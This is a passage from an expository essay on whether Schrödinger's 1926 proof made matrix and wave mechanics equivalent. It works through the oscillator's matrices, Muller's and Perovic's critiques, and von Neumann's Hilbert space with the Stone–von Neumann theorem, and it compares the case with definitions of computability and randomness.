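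The equations of motion hold as well. In matrix mechanics, the rate of change of q is i/ħ times Hq − qH. With H diagonal, the (m, n) entry of Hq − qH is (Eₘ − Eₙ)qₘₙ, so qₘₙ oscillates at a frequency proportional to the difference between the two energies, which is Bohr's rule for the frequency of the light.

A classical formula that contains a product such as p²q² doesn't specify the order of the factors, which matters for operators but not for numbers, so physicists had to choose an order separately. Born and Jordan had chosen the average of p²q², pq²p and q²p² because they wanted energy to be conserved. Most physicists now use a rule that Hermann Weyl proposed in 1926, which adds the same three products but counts pq²p twice and divides by four. For p²q², the two results differ by ħ²/6.

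de Gosson (2014), in *Born–Jordan Quantization and the Equivalence of Matrix and Wave Mechanics*, argues that wave mechanics is therefore equivalent to matrix mechanics only if it uses Born and Jordan's rule. He adds that the rules give the same operator whenever the energy is an ordinary sum of kinetic and potential energy, as it is for the oscillator and for hydrogen. His point seems to be less about the translation than about what comes before it. Schrödinger's construction turns any operator into a matrix, but it doesn't determine which operator corresponds to a classical quantity.

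### The harmonic oscillator in numbers

We can check all this for the oscillator, in the same units as before. Its two lowest eigenfunctions are

- φ₀ = c exp(−x²/2), with energy 1/2;
- φ₁ = √2 c x exp(−x²/2), with energy 3/2.

The constant c is 1 divided by the fourth root of π, which makes the integrals of φ₀² and φ₁² equal to 1. We need two standard integrals over the whole line: exp(−x²) integrates to √π, and x² exp(−x²) integrates to √π/2.

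The entry q₀₁ is the integral of φ₀ x φ₁. The product is √2 c² x² exp(−x²), and c² is 1/√π, so

q₀₁ = √2 × (1/√π) × (√π/2) = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

For p₀₁ we need the derivative of φ₁, which is √2 c (1 − x²) exp(−x²/2). Multiplying by φ₀ and integrating gives √2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/√2, and the factor −i makes this −i/√2. The only non-zero entries of q and p are those between neighbouring states, and the rest of these can be calculated in the same way.

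| Entry | q | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1/√2 | −i/√2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/√2 | i/√2 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | −i |
| 2, 1 | 1 | i |

The top-left entry of qp is the sum of q₀ₖpₖ₀ over all k. Only k = 1 contributes, so the entry is (1/√2)(i/√2) = i/2. The top-left entry of pq is (−i/√2)(1/√2) = −i/2. The difference is i, which is iħ in these units, matching the commutation relation qp − pq = iħ.

This example also shows why the trace argument does not apply to the infinite matrices. If we keep only the first two rows and columns, the diagonal of qp − pq is i, −i. If we keep three, it is i, i, −2i. The last entry is always wrong by just enough to make the sum zero. Adding another row and column corrects that entry but makes the new last entry wrong. The infinite matrices have no last row, so every diagonal entry is i.

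The energy matrix is half of p² + q². The top-left entries of q² and p² are q₀₁q₁₀ and p₀₁p₁₀, which both equal 1/2, so the top-left entry of the energy matrix is also 1/2, the lowest energy. The entry for states 0 and 2 is zero, as it should be, because the 1/√2 from q² cancels the −1/√2 from p².

A physicist who had never heard of wave functions could have obtained the same entries. The spring's force makes the acceleration of q equal to −q. The entry qₘₙ oscillates at the frequency Eₘ − Eₙ in these units, so its acceleration is −(Eₘ − Eₙ)² qₘₙ. This equals −qₘₙ only if qₘₙ is zero or the energies differ by 1, which is why the table's only nonzero entries link neighbouring states. The momentum is the rate of change of q, so pₘₙ is i(Eₘ − Eₙ)qₘₙ. With this momentum, the top-left entry of the commutation relation gives 2|q₀₁|² = 1, so the size of q₀₁ is 1/√2. The next diagonal entry gives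 2|q₁₂|² − 2|q₀₁|² = 1, so the size of q₁₂ is 1.

This calculation gives the sizes of the entries but not their phases. Wave mechanics has the same freedom, because −φ₁ also solves the equation, and using it instead of φ₁ would change the signs of q₀₁ and q₁₂.

### From matrices back to waves

The construction so far runs from wave functions to matrices. To show that the theories were equivalent, Schrödinger also had to start from the numbers in the matrices and recover the functions. His argument used the powers of q. The operator q multiplies by x, so qᵏ multiplies by xᵏ, and the entry of the matrix qᵏ for m and n is

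(qᵏ)ₘₙ = ∫ xᵏ φₘφₙ dx.

We can calculate these integrals without knowing the functions by multiplying the matrix q by itself. The integrals for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on are called the moments of φₘφₙ. Schrödinger held that, under very general conditions, a function's moments determine the function. If so, the matrices determine every product φₘφₙ, including every square φₙ², from which we can find the wave functions.

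For the oscillator's lowest state this works. The top-left entry of q² is 1/2. The top-left entry of q⁴ is a sum over all the ways of going from state 0 back to state 0 in four steps between neighbours. There are two:

- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4;
- 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 contributes 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

For q⁴ the total is 3/4. The same method gives 15/8 for q⁶ and 0 for odd powers, since an odd number of steps can't end where it began. The only non-negative function with these moments is exp(−x²)/√π, and its square root is φ₀. The entries for 0 and 1 give the moments of φ₀φ₁, which determine that product. We can then divide it by φ₀, which is never zero, to find φ₁.

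Schrödinger's general claim was too strong because different functions can share all their moments. This is one reason later writers judged his proof incomplete.

### Pauli and Eckart

Pauli found the connection on his own. Blum and Jähnert date his letter about it to Jordan to 12 April 1926, a month before Schrödinger's proof appeared in print. A record in CERN's *Pauli letter collection* (2001) describes a letter to Jordan, probably the same one, in which Pauli gives his first impressions of Schrödinger's first paper and works out its relation to the Göttingen theory of Heisenberg, Born and Jordan. Pauli also wrote the matrix entries as integrals over two wave functions. His version was purely formal and made no immediate claim about how atoms emit light, though he expected that the integrals would prove to describe beats between matter waves. No surviving document shows how he found the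 connection.

The American physicist Carl Eckart also published a proof. Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, dates Schrödinger's proof to March 1926 and Eckart's to September, while Madrid Casado calls Eckart's "simultaneous". Muller's date fits better, because Schrödinger's paper came out in German in May and Eckart's appeared at least two months later, in volume 28 of the *Physical Review*, which ran from July to December. "Simultaneous" can at most describe the work itself, which de Gosson says Eckart did independently. Madrid Casado regards Eckart's method as a special case of Schrödinger's, with the same gap in the step from matrices back to wave functions.

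### The notebooks

Blum and Jähnert studied Schrödinger's notebooks and letters and found that his proof of the equivalence between wave and matrix mechanics grew out of an attempt to calculate the light that atoms emit. Historians have usually assumed that he set out to explain why two such different theories agreed, and that he succeeded by seeing how matrices relate to differential operators.

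At the start of 1926 wave mechanics gave the energies of an atom but did not explain the light it emits. Schrödinger first tried an explanation based on acoustic beats. Two notes slightly out of tune produce a beat whose frequency is the difference between theirs. Similarly, if an atom vibrated in two of its wave functions at once, the beat would have the frequency that Bohr's rule gives for the light. The physicists Arnold Sommerfeld and Wilhelm Wien were unconvinced, and the idea did not predict how bright each spectral line should be. On 29 January Schrödinger told Sommerfeld that finding a rule for the brightness and polarisation of the light was among the most important tasks ahead.

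He found the rule in February while calculating how an electric field shifts the energy levels of hydrogen (the Stark effect). The calculation required integrals of the form ∫ φₘ z φₙ, where z is the electron's position along the direction of the field. Most of these integrals were zero. The nonzero ones were for pairs of states that obeyed the known selection rules, which restrict the transitions that can produce light.

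Schrödinger suspected that some integral over two wave functions would give the brightness of a spectral line, but he didn't know which. His notes show several attempts:

- He took the integral that gives the energy of one state, ∫ φₙ H φₙ, and changed one of the two functions. The result is zero for every pair of different states, because H is diagonal.
- He replaced H with a derivative. This gave the right selection rule for the oscillator, but for a rotating body it allowed no transitions at all.
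- He went back to the integral with the coordinate z in it, from the Stark effect.

He called the calculations with this last integral "dogmatic", by which he meant that he had a formula without a physical reason for it.

Meanwhile Schrödinger was making no progress in comparing the two theories directly. He told Wien on 22 February that he firmly believed in a deep connection between them, but that Weyl, with whom he had discussed it at length, hadn't been able to find it. A single page in a notebook, headed with the names of Born and Heisenberg, breaks off with the words "I cannot do anything with this."

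In matrix mechanics, the brightness of spectral lines depends on the entries of the position matrix q, so Schrödinger found q by setting those entries equal to his integral. He had no measurable quantity to guide him to p, and his first formula wrongly multiplied φₘφₙ by the derivative of the atom's whole wave function instead of applying the derivative to φₙ. He took a few more days to find the right formula, interrupted by news of a paper by Cornelius Lanczos that recast matrix mechanics in terms of continuous functions. He could then derive the rest from q and p by algebra. He finished on 9 March and wrote to Max Planck two days later that, on a formal mathematical level, the two theories were "almost identical".

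The evidence for this order of events is good. Some of Schrödinger's notes are undated, and Blum and Jähnert date them by comparing them with his letters, but he would hardly have written the wrong formula for p after he had the proof. In May he also told the physicist Gregor Wentzel that the selection rules had been his "first hint" for deciphering the matrix entries.

Blum and Jähnert describe the appearance of the selection rules as partly accidental, since Schrödinger was calculating energies, not light. In hindsight, the rules appeared because both calculations use the matrix of z, though Schrödinger didn't yet know he was using a matrix. The energy of an electron in a uniform field is proportional to z, and the light polarised along that direction depends on how z oscillates.

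They conclude that Schrödinger constructed a connection between the theories rather than discovering a structure that already underlay them. The notebooks support this as an account of what he did, but they don't explain why the connection worked. Selection rules for hydrogen led him to the formula for q, but the commutation relation and the equations of motion then held for every system he could write down, including ones he had never considered.

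The proof also changed Schrödinger's view of the light atoms emit. If an atom vibrates in two of its wave functions at once, and φ² describes how its electric charge is spread out, the charge oscillates at the beat frequency. The position matrix entry qₘₙ gives the size of this oscillation, from which classical electromagnetic theory gives the brightness of the light. In his equivalence paper, translated into Italian as *Sul rapporto della meccanica quantistica di Heisenberg-Born-Jordan con la mia*, Schrödinger wrote that the two theories were entirely equivalent and that the only reason to prefer one was convenience of calculation. He nevertheless thought that only wave mechanics gave an intuitive picture of what the matrix entries meant.

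Heisenberg rejected Schrödinger's physical picture but used his method. He told Pauli in June that the main advantage of Schrödinger's work was that one could now calculate matrix elements. A physicist could find a single entry from two wave functions and one integral, without having to find the whole infinite matrix at once. Bohr, Pauli and Born likewise continued to think of atoms as jumping between states, and used Schrödinger's moving charge only to work out how likely each jump was.

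## From the 1926 proof to von Neumann's theorem

Physicists accepted Schrödinger's proof quickly, and textbooks have repeated its conclusion ever since. Muller calls that conclusion the "Equivalence Myth". He argues that the proof has gaps, and that nobody could have filled them in March 1926 because the two theories were not then equivalent. In his view they became equivalent only after physicists and mathematicians altered both, a process that ended in 1932 with John von Neumann's book on the mathematical foundations of quantum mechanics.

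### Two theories with different contents

Muller follows the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who thought of a physical theory as a class of mathematical structures, each describing one system. On this view two theories are mathematically equivalent if their structures for the same system are always isomorphic. Muller reconstructed the structures from the papers available in March 1926 and found several mismatches:

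- Wave mechanics had a space of wave functions, each describing a possible condition of an atom. Matrix mechanics had no space of states, only arrays whose entries referred to pairs of states. Heisenberg recalled in 1972 that "we did not know what the word 'state' could mean".
- Matrix mechanics had an equation for how quantities change over time, although Born, Heisenberg and Jordan applied it only to periodic motion. Wave mechanics had no law of change until June, when Schrödinger found his time-dependent equation.
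- The position matrix was different at every moment, so there were infinitely many of them. Wave mechanics had one fixed position operator.
- Schrödinger described electrons as densities of charge and matter in ordinary space. Matrix mechanics had no counterpart to the densities or to the space.
- Jordan had replaced the electric and magnetic fields with matrices, while Schrödinger kept the classical fields.

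A difference in ingredients does not prove much, since the theories of < and ≤ also have different basic symbols but each can define the other's. Muller's stronger point is that in 1926 nobody knew how to define the missing ingredients. A wave physicist could write "the scattered electron is detected in region A", but a matrix physicist had an infinite array for each coordinate and no rule connecting arrays to regions. Heisenberg raised the same difficulty with Pauli in February 1927, asking how positions could have probabilities if the theory did not define positions.

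The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson had questioned the equivalence in the early 1960s. According to Muller, Hanson thought that Schrödinger had shown how to translate each theory into the other, but that the equivalence held only for bounded operators, which cannot enlarge a function by more than some fixed factor. This would exclude the position operator, which multiplies a function by x, because the enlargement grows without limit as the function moves away from the origin. Muller thinks the restriction comes from confusing two technical properties, and he uses the sentence about region A to show that Schrödinger's translation also failed.

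Muller also argues that the theories made different predictions. Schrödinger thought of the electron as a smear of charge whose density at each point is e|φ|², where e is the electron's charge. In hydrogen's lowest state, about 32% of this charge lies within one Bohr radius of the nucleus, so a detector filling that region should find about 0.32e. Nothing in matrix mechanics suggested that a detector could find a fraction of e, and no experiment has found one. Muller concedes that Schrödinger published the formula e|φ|² three months after the proof, but adds that Schrödinger already had another formula for the charge density in March.

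This counts against the equivalence if the charge density was part of wave mechanics, but not if it was only a way of picturing it. Heisenberg treated it as interpretation, so he could use Schrödinger's equation while rejecting Schrödinger's picture of electrons. Muller replies that the density was as much a part of the mathematics as the wave function, and that Heisenberg used the distinction between formalism and interpretation to discard what he disliked. Muller seems right about wave mechanics as Schrödinger understood it, but a physicist who wanted only the energies and the spectral lines could still drop the density without changing any calculation.

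### The step from matrices back to waves

To get from matrices back to wave functions, Schrödinger assumed that a function's moments determine it. Muller points out that mathematicians had already studied this problem. In 1920 Hans Hamburger had found the exact condition under which a list of numbers gives the moments of some non-negative distribution. The conditions under which only one distribution fits are harder to state and check, and Schrödinger mentioned neither set of conditions.

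An example shows how the assumption can fail. For positive x, let f(x) = exp(−(ln x)²/2)/x, and let g(x) be f(x) times 1 + ½ sin(2π ln x). Both are positive, smooth and smaller than any power of 1/x at large distances. To compare their moments, substitute y = ln x. The difference between the kth moments is then half the integral of

exp(ky − y²/2) sin(2πy)

over the whole line. This integral is zero for every whole number k, because the exponential is symmetric about y = k and the sine is antisymmetric about the same point. So f and g have all their moments in common, and the matrices qᵏ cannot tell them apart.

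Muller has several further objections:

- Schrödinger assumed that the wave functions were positive and real. The oscillator's φ₁ changes sign, and some of his own solutions for a rotating body are complex.
- Waves for electrons that escape from an atom do not fade fast enough for the integrals to exist.
- The functions would also have to reproduce the momentum matrix, and Schrödinger never checked that they do.

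Some of these objections are more serious than others. We can recover the sign of φ₁ from the product φ₀φ₁, as in the oscillator example. Moments determine any function that fades at least as fast as an exponential, as the bound states of the oscillator and of hydrogen do. Schrödinger's claim therefore holds for the bound states he had in mind, but he did not prove it, and it does not help with unbound electrons.

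Schrödinger admitted another gap in a footnote. He had shown that no matrix comes from more than one operator, but not that every matrix comes from one. Suppose a matrix has 1 for every entry in its first column. It turns the sequence 1, 0, 0, … into 1, 1, 1, …, whose squares add up to infinity, so no wave function corresponds to the result. The rules of matrix mechanics did not exclude such a matrix.

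### What Schrödinger set out to prove

Perovic (2007), in *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, replies that Muller has judged the proof by a standard it was never meant to meet. On Perovic's reading, Schrödinger wanted to show that the two theories agreed about the stationary states of Bohr's atom. Wave mechanics had already given Bohr's energy levels for hydrogen, and the question was whether the connection extended to matrix mechanics. To answer it, Schrödinger only needed to build the matrices from the eigenfunctions and show that they satisfied the Göttingen equations of motion, so the return from matrices to waves was an afterthought.

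The order of Schrödinger's paper supports this. Perovic notes that Schrödinger first remarks that he might as well speak of one theory, and only then briefly sketches the return from matrices to wave functions. Perovic also denies that anyone in 1926 believed the two theories made the same predictions in general. Schrödinger claimed only that they agreed "with regard to the known facts", and physicists were still testing whether individual atoms exchange energy with light gradually or all at once. The results did not fully persuade Schrödinger until 1927.

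Schrödinger's own words are harder to reconcile with Perovic's reading. He wrote that the theories were "completely equivalent from the mathematical point of view" and that the equivalence "also exists conversely". Perovic treats the first remark as an overstatement. The notebooks partly support him, since they show that the proof came from Schrödinger's search for a rule for the brightness of spectral lines, not from a plan to prove an isomorphism. But they also suggest that brightness mattered more to Schrödinger at that point than Bohr's energy levels.

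Perovic's larger concern is that Muller makes the physicists look irrational for accepting a faulty proof. They had good reason to accept what they mostly used, a method for calculating matrix entries from bound-state wave functions. That doesn't make the stronger claim in Schrödinger's paper true, and Muller is right that later writers repeated it.

### The laws of motion

Both sides of this dispute focus on matching matrices with operators. Taschetto and Correa da Silva (2024), in *The Dual Dynamical Foundation of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics*, argue that a perfect match would not have proved the theories equivalent. Schrödinger noted that his rule for turning operators into matrices is the same whatever forces act. Two theories can therefore have matching quantities but different laws for how a system changes.

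In March 1926 matrix mechanics and wave mechanics had different laws. Matrix mechanics assumed that atoms jump between stationary states and had a rule for the brightness of the light they emit, while wave mechanics had neither. Schrödinger then adopted the brightness rule from matrix mechanics, and the matrix physicists later adopted his wave equation.

Taschetto and Correa da Silva think the agreement on energies needs less explanation than Schrödinger supposed, because both theories contain the canonical commutation relation. They think the question to explain is how such different starting points both led to this relation. They find the answer in the action, a quantity from classical mechanics that equals ∫ p dq − ∫ H dt taken along a motion.

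Matrix mechanics grew from the integral ∫ p dq, which the older quantum theory required to be a whole number times Planck's constant h when taken over one full orbit. Born had a method for making classical formulas discontinuous by replacing derivatives with differences between states. The derivative of the integral with respect to itself is 1, and applying Born's method to this equation gives the diagonal entries of qp − pq = iħ.

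Wave mechanics grew from the energy term. Schrödinger began with the classical equation

(1/2m)(dS/dq)² + V − E = 0,

where S is the action, and substituted S = ħ log ψ. After multiplying by ψ², the left side becomes

(ħ²/2m)(ψ′)² + (V − E)ψ².

Schrödinger required that the integral of this expression over all space not change, to first order, when ψ changes slightly. This condition gives his wave equation, whereas setting the expression to zero everywhere would only restate classical mechanics. Taschetto and Correa da Silva argue that the condition also turns momentum into the operator −iħ d/dq, and that the commutation relation was therefore in wave mechanics from the start. Muller had held that Schrödinger introduced the operators only for the equivalence proof.

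Their derivation is illuminating as mathematics but less convincing as history, because Schrödinger's notebooks contain a wrong formula for the momentum matrix weeks after he had derived the wave equation. He would hardly have made that mistake if he had seen the momentum operator in his derivation. A shared commutation relation also guarantees equal energies only under further conditions, which von Neumann later had to state.

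### Transformation theory

Around the end of 1926 Dirac and Jordan independently found a common framework for matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, called transformation theory. A wave function φₙ(x) has two labels, the energy state n and the position x. Dirac and Jordan in effect treated it as a matrix with a numbered column for each energy state and a continuous range of rows for position. This matrix converts a description in which position is diagonal into one in which energy is diagonal, so solving the wave equation means finding the matrix.

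Born had meanwhile proposed in the summer of 1926 that |φₙ(x)|² gives the probability of finding the particle near x, not a density of charge. Transformation theory extended this rule to any pair of quantities. The squared magnitude of an entry in the conversion matrix gives the probability of a value of one quantity when we know the value of the other.

A matrix with continuous rows and columns needs a continuous version of the identity matrix, whose entries are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Dirac used δ(x − x′), which is zero unless x = x′ and whose integral is 1. The entries for position are then x δ(x − x′), and those for momentum are −iħ δ′(x − x′), where δ′ is the derivative of δ. The commutation relation takes one line:

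qp − pq has the entries −iħ (x − x′) δ′(x − x′) = iħ δ(x − x′).

The last step uses the rule y δ′(y) = −δ(y), which follows from integration by parts. The result is iħ times the identity, as it should be.

No function behaves like δ, because a function that is zero except at one point has integral 0, however large its value there. In 1949 Laurent Schwartz rigorously defined δ as a different kind of object, though Muller notes that some expressions in Dirac's formalism, such as the inner product of δ with itself, remain undefined. In 1932 von Neumann had refused to use δ and looked for another way to unify the theories.

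### One space in two copies

Dirac and Jordan had tried to treat the whole numbers, which label the rows of a matrix, like the points of space. Von Neumann thought this was a mistake because the two have little in common, and he compared the functions on them instead. A function on the whole numbers is a sequence c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The collection of sequences whose squared sizes have a finite sum is isomorphic to the collection of functions on the line whose squared sizes have a finite integral. Hilbert had proved part of this in 1906, and Frigyes Riesz and Ernst Fischer supplied the rest.

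The isomorphism uses Schrödinger's axes φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … and matches a function f with the sequence of its coordinates cₙ along them. The sum of |cₙ|² equals the integral of |f|², and adding up the terms cₙφₙ gives f back. The space of sequences and the space of functions are two copies of what von Neumann called a Hilbert space, his name for any space with the properties they share.

For the oscillator, take f = (φ₀ + φ₁)/√2, which matches the sequence 1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0, …. Its average position is the integral of x f², which is 1/√2. To find it from the sequence, we first multiply the sequence by the position matrix. The first two entries of the result are both 1/2. We then multiply each entry by the matching entry of the original sequence and add the products, which gives 1/√2 × 1/2 + 1/√2 × 1/2 = 1/√2.

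A matrix physicist can now also make sense of regions of space. Take the region x > 0. The corresponding matrix has the entries ∫ φₘφₙ dx, where the integral covers only that region. Its first two rows and columns are:

| | n = 0 | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 0.5 | 0.399 |
| m = 1 | 0.399 | 0.5 |

For the state above, the probability of finding the particle in the region is half the sum of these four numbers, or about 0.90. Integrating f² from 0 to infinity gives the same answer. Von Neumann's spectral theorem, from 1929, guarantees that the position operator determines such a matrix for every region. Muller argues that before then nobody could have stated position probabilities in matrix language, and so nobody could have proved the theories equivalent.

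A few statements about wave functions cannot be translated into statements about sequences. Changing a function at a single point leaves all its coordinates the same, so the sequence of coordinates does not determine the function's value at any one point. This does not affect the theory's predictions, because probabilities depend on integrals.

### What had to change

The two theories that von Neumann showed to be equivalent were not quite those of March 1926.

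| | Matrix mechanics | Wave mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up | Its refusal to describe states; its restriction to periodic motion; fields made of matrices | Charge and matter densities; the classical fields they were meant to produce |
| Added | Sequences as states; probabilities for position and momentum | The time-dependent equation; Born's probabilities; operators for every measurable quantity |

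Matrix physicists also had to change their idea of a matrix. They had treated a matrix as complete in itself, but in a Hilbert space it only partly describes an operator. The operator also needs a domain, the set of states on which it acts. For example, 1/√(1 + x²) is an acceptable wave function because its square has a finite integral. The position operator multiplies a wave function by x, which in this case gives a function whose square has an infinite integral, so the operator cannot act on this state.

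The mismatch between Heisenberg's changing matrices and Schrödinger's fixed operator also disappeared. The time-dependent equation gives an operator T(t) that takes each state to the state it becomes after time t. Letting the states change and keeping the position operator q fixed, as Schrödinger did, gives the same value for every average as keeping the states fixed and replacing q by T(t)⁻¹ q T(t), as Heisenberg did.

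For the theories to be equivalent, the isomorphism between sequences and functions must also match their position and momentum operators. An isomorphism alone is not enough, because functions on a line, on a plane and on the nine-dimensional space of positions of three particles form isomorphic Hilbert spaces, although the systems are different.

### The Stone–von Neumann theorem

Marshall Stone announced a theorem about this in 1930, and von Neumann published a proof in 1931. It concerns a form of the commutation relation due to Weyl, who replaced position and momentum with their exponentials:

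- U(a) = exp(iap/ħ), which for Schrödinger's operators shifts a function by a, turning f(x) into f(x + a);
- V(b) = exp(ibq/ħ), which multiplies f(x) by exp(ibx/ħ).

Shifting after multiplying gives exp(ib(x + a)/ħ) f(x + a), while multiplying after shifting gives exp(ibx/ħ) f(x + a). So

U(a) V(b) = exp(iab/ħ) V(b) U(a).

Suppose that some Hilbert space has two families of unitary operators, U(a) and V(b), with a and b running over all real numbers. Suppose also that:

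- shifts add up, so that U(a)U(a′) = U(a + a′), and the same holds for V;
- Weyl's relation holds for every a and b;
- U(a) and V(b) change each state only slightly when a and b are small;
- no smaller closed subspace, apart from the one containing only zero, is left unchanged by all of the operators, a property that mathematicians call irreducibility.

Then some unitary map from this space to the square-integrable functions on the line turns U(a) into Schrödinger's shift and V(b) into his multiplication. The same holds for any finite number of degrees of freedom, with one pair of families for each degree. A pair of matrices that satisfies the conditions is therefore Schrödinger's pair in other coordinates.

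In outline, the proof averages all the products of U(a) and V(b) with a bell-shaped weight. For Schrödinger's operators, this average is the projection onto the oscillator's lowest state, φ₀. Weyl's relation alone fixes how the average multiplies with itself and with the other operators, so in any other space it must project onto a state Ω that behaves the same way. For example, in units where ħ is 1, the inner product of Ω with U(a)Ω must be exp(−a²/4), the same as the inner product of φ₀ with its shifted copy. Matching the shifts and multiples of Ω with those of φ₀ therefore preserves every inner product. By irreducibility, combinations of these states come as close as we like to every state in the space, so the matching extends to all of it.

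Each condition rules out a counterexample. Weyl's form is necessary because the original relation can hold for operators that describe a different system. Consider a particle on a ring of length 1, with position q between 0 and 1 and momentum p = −iħ d/dx. The relation qp − pq = iħ holds for all smooth functions that vanish at 0 and 1, and such functions approximate every state. But q never exceeds 1 and p takes only discrete values, so no unitary map can turn this pair into Schrödinger's. Weyl's relation fails here. Shifting a narrow bump at 0.1 left by 0.3 takes it round the ring to 0.8, and the factor that should be exp(0.3ib/ħ) becomes exp(−0.7ib/ħ). For the same reason, the relation shared by the two theories of 1926 did not by itself guarantee that they gave the same energies.

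Without continuity there may be no momentum operator. Suppose the states are functions that are non-zero at only countably many points of the line and whose squared values have a finite sum. We can shift and multiply these functions as before, and Weyl's relation holds. But if a function is non-zero at only one point, any shift, however small, makes it perpendicular to the original function. Momentum measures the rate at which a state changes as we shift it, and here that rate does not exist.

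The irreducibility condition excludes solutions that contain more than one copy of Schrödinger's operators. An electron has spin, for example, so its wave function has two components, and position and momentum act on each in the same way. This gives two copies of the operators, which no unitary map can turn into one. Without the condition, the theorem still holds in a weaker form, and every solution is a collection of copies of Schrödinger's.

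### What the theorem settles

In 1997 Muller used the theorem to repair Schrödinger's step from matrices back to waves, but he withdrew the argument after the physicist N. P. Landsman asked him what the theorem contributed. Muller (1999) explains in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics (Addendum)* that he had shown only that there are as many sets of axes as pairs of matrices, which follows from simple counting. Schrödinger needed his own integrals to match them, and for some systems those integrals do not exist. The derivatives of some hydrogen wave functions become infinite at the nucleus. If we add a bounded but infinitely jagged force field to the oscillator's, its lowest wave function is not smooth on any interval, so the integrals for high powers of momentum do not exist.

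Muller concludes that the theories are still not equivalent in Schrödinger's sense. This conclusion seems to be more about Schrödinger's method than about the theories. Weyl's operators act on every state, smooth or not, and von Neumann's theorem does not depend on any of the integrals that fail.

Taschetto and Correa da Silva raise a different objection. Von Neumann's quantum mechanics has two laws of change. Between measurements a state follows Schrödinger's time-dependent equation, and at a measurement it jumps at random to one of several possible states. They point out that the theorem matches the operators, including the energy, but doesn't imply that there are jumps. They are right, so the theorem could not have made the theories of March 1926 equivalent. However, a unitary map also carries the rule for the jumps from one space to the other, so once both theories had adopted the same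 two laws, no disagreement remained between them.

### Infinitely many degrees of freedom

The theorem fails when the number of degrees of freedom is infinite. One example is an endless row of oscillators, with positions q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, in units where ħ, the mass and the stiffness of each spring are all 1. One possible state space consists of the states we can build, or approximate as closely as we like, by starting with every oscillator in its lowest state and exciting finitely many of them. Position and momentum operators for all the oscillators act on this space and satisfy Weyl's relations, along with the theorem's continuity and irreducibility conditions.

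Adding 1 to each position and keeping the momenta gives new operators that satisfy the same commutation relations. With finitely many oscillators, a unitary map takes the old operators to the new ones, but with infinitely many, no such map exists. In the lowest state, the average position of the first N oscillators has mean square 1/(2N), which shrinks to zero as N grows, and exciting finitely many oscillators does not change this limit. So the old average tends to 0 in every state, and the new one tends to 1. A unitary map from the old positions to the new ones would give both averages the same limit.

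The inner product from von Neumann's proof shows why the theorem fails for infinitely many oscillators. Shifting one oscillator by 1 leaves an overlap of exp(−1/4), or about 0.78, between its old and new lowest states. For ten oscillators, each shifted by 1, the overlap is about 0.08, and for a hundred it is about 10⁻¹¹. For infinitely many it is zero, and the shifted state lies outside the original space.

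This problem arises throughout quantum field theory, because a field behaves like an infinite collection of oscillators. In infinite space, if two fields have non-interacting particles of different masses, their position-like and momentum-like operators satisfy the same relations but are not unitarily equivalent. In 1955 Rudolf Haag found that, under the usual assumptions of relativistic field theory, an interacting field cannot share a representation with a non-interacting one, although physicists' standard method of calculation treats interactions as small corrections to a non-interacting field. Some mathematical physicists respond by taking the algebra of Weyl's operators as the basic object, since it is the same in every representation, and choosing the Hilbert space to suit the physical situation.

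The matrix physicists had already met a system of this kind. In 1926 Jordan treated the electromagnetic field with matrices in place of ordinary numbers, an early attempt at a quantum field theory. His treatment was among the parts of matrix mechanics that were left out before the two theories could be proved equivalent.

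## What made these equivalences possible

The definitions of computability from the 1930s agreed for whole numbers, but later definitions for real numbers did not. Matrix and wave mechanics agreed once physicists had changed both. Five conditions might explain why some rival formalisms turn out to be equivalent:

- People had settled what the formalisms should capture before anyone built them.
- Each formalism had a way to encode the other's objects.
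- The class of things they captured resisted enlargement, so adding further reasonable operations gave nothing new.
- Both formalisms described a single structure, which someone identified later.
- Somebody knew both formalisms well.

A condition explains little about why formalisms turned out to be equivalent if it also held for rivals that did not. The rival models of computing with real numbers are one such case. Two others, one from mathematics and one from the same months of 1926 as Schrödinger's proof, will also help test the conditions.

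### Random sequences and quantised fields

Since the early twentieth century, mathematicians have tried to define what makes a single infinite sequence of 0s and 1s random. *Confluence and Classification*, by the philosopher Chen (2024), describes three approaches, summarized roughly below.

- Probability: the sequence passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. A test is a program that describes smaller and smaller sets of sequences, the nth with probability at most 1/2ⁿ, and a sequence fails if it belongs to all of them. For example, the nth set might contain the sequences with 0 in each of the first n even positions.
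- Betting: a gambler who bets on one digit after another cannot win an unlimited amount, as long as a program can approximate the gambler's winnings from below.
- Compression: for some fixed c and every n, no program shorter than n − c prints the first n digits. The programs must be written in a language in which no program is the beginning of another. Without that rule, no infinite sequence would count as random.

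The same sequences satisfy all three definitions. In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a thesis modelled on the Church–Turing thesis, that these are exactly the sequences we intuitively call random.

Chen reports the philosopher Christopher Porter's objection that there are other groups of equivalent definitions. If the tests may use the answers to the halting problem (whether each program eventually stops), fewer sequences pass. If the gambler and the compressing programs may use them too, all three approaches again define the same, smaller class. Requiring instead that a program can calculate the gambler's winnings exactly rules out some strategies, so more sequences count as random. Porter concludes that no single definition captures the intuitive idea of randomness.

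The other case concerns light. In his equivalence paper Schrödinger wrote that the coupling between an atom and the electromagnetic field was perhaps the "cardinal question" of atomic dynamics. Born and Jordan wanted to replace the field with matrices, as they had done with position. Schrödinger wanted to keep James Clerk Maxwell's equations for the field unchanged. The wave function would determine the electric charges in those equations, and the resulting field would act back on the wave function. Blum and Jähnert write that the two programmes continued to compete into the 1930s and both ran into serious difficulties, Schrödinger's programme sooner.

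The two approaches could not be proved equivalent because they make different predictions. A classical wave splits at a half-silvered mirror, so detectors on both sides should sometimes respond to the same faint flash, whereas a quantised field delivers a single quantum of light to one side or the other. John Clauser did the experiment in 1974, and the result agreed with the quantised field's prediction.

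### A target fixed in advance

In the two successful cases, computation and quantum mechanics, the formalisms had a target that did not depend on them. Logicians could agree that addition, factorials and the nth prime were calculable before they had any definition of calculability, and Kleene tested the lambda calculus on one such function after another. Physicists had already measured spectral lines and knew the selection rules.

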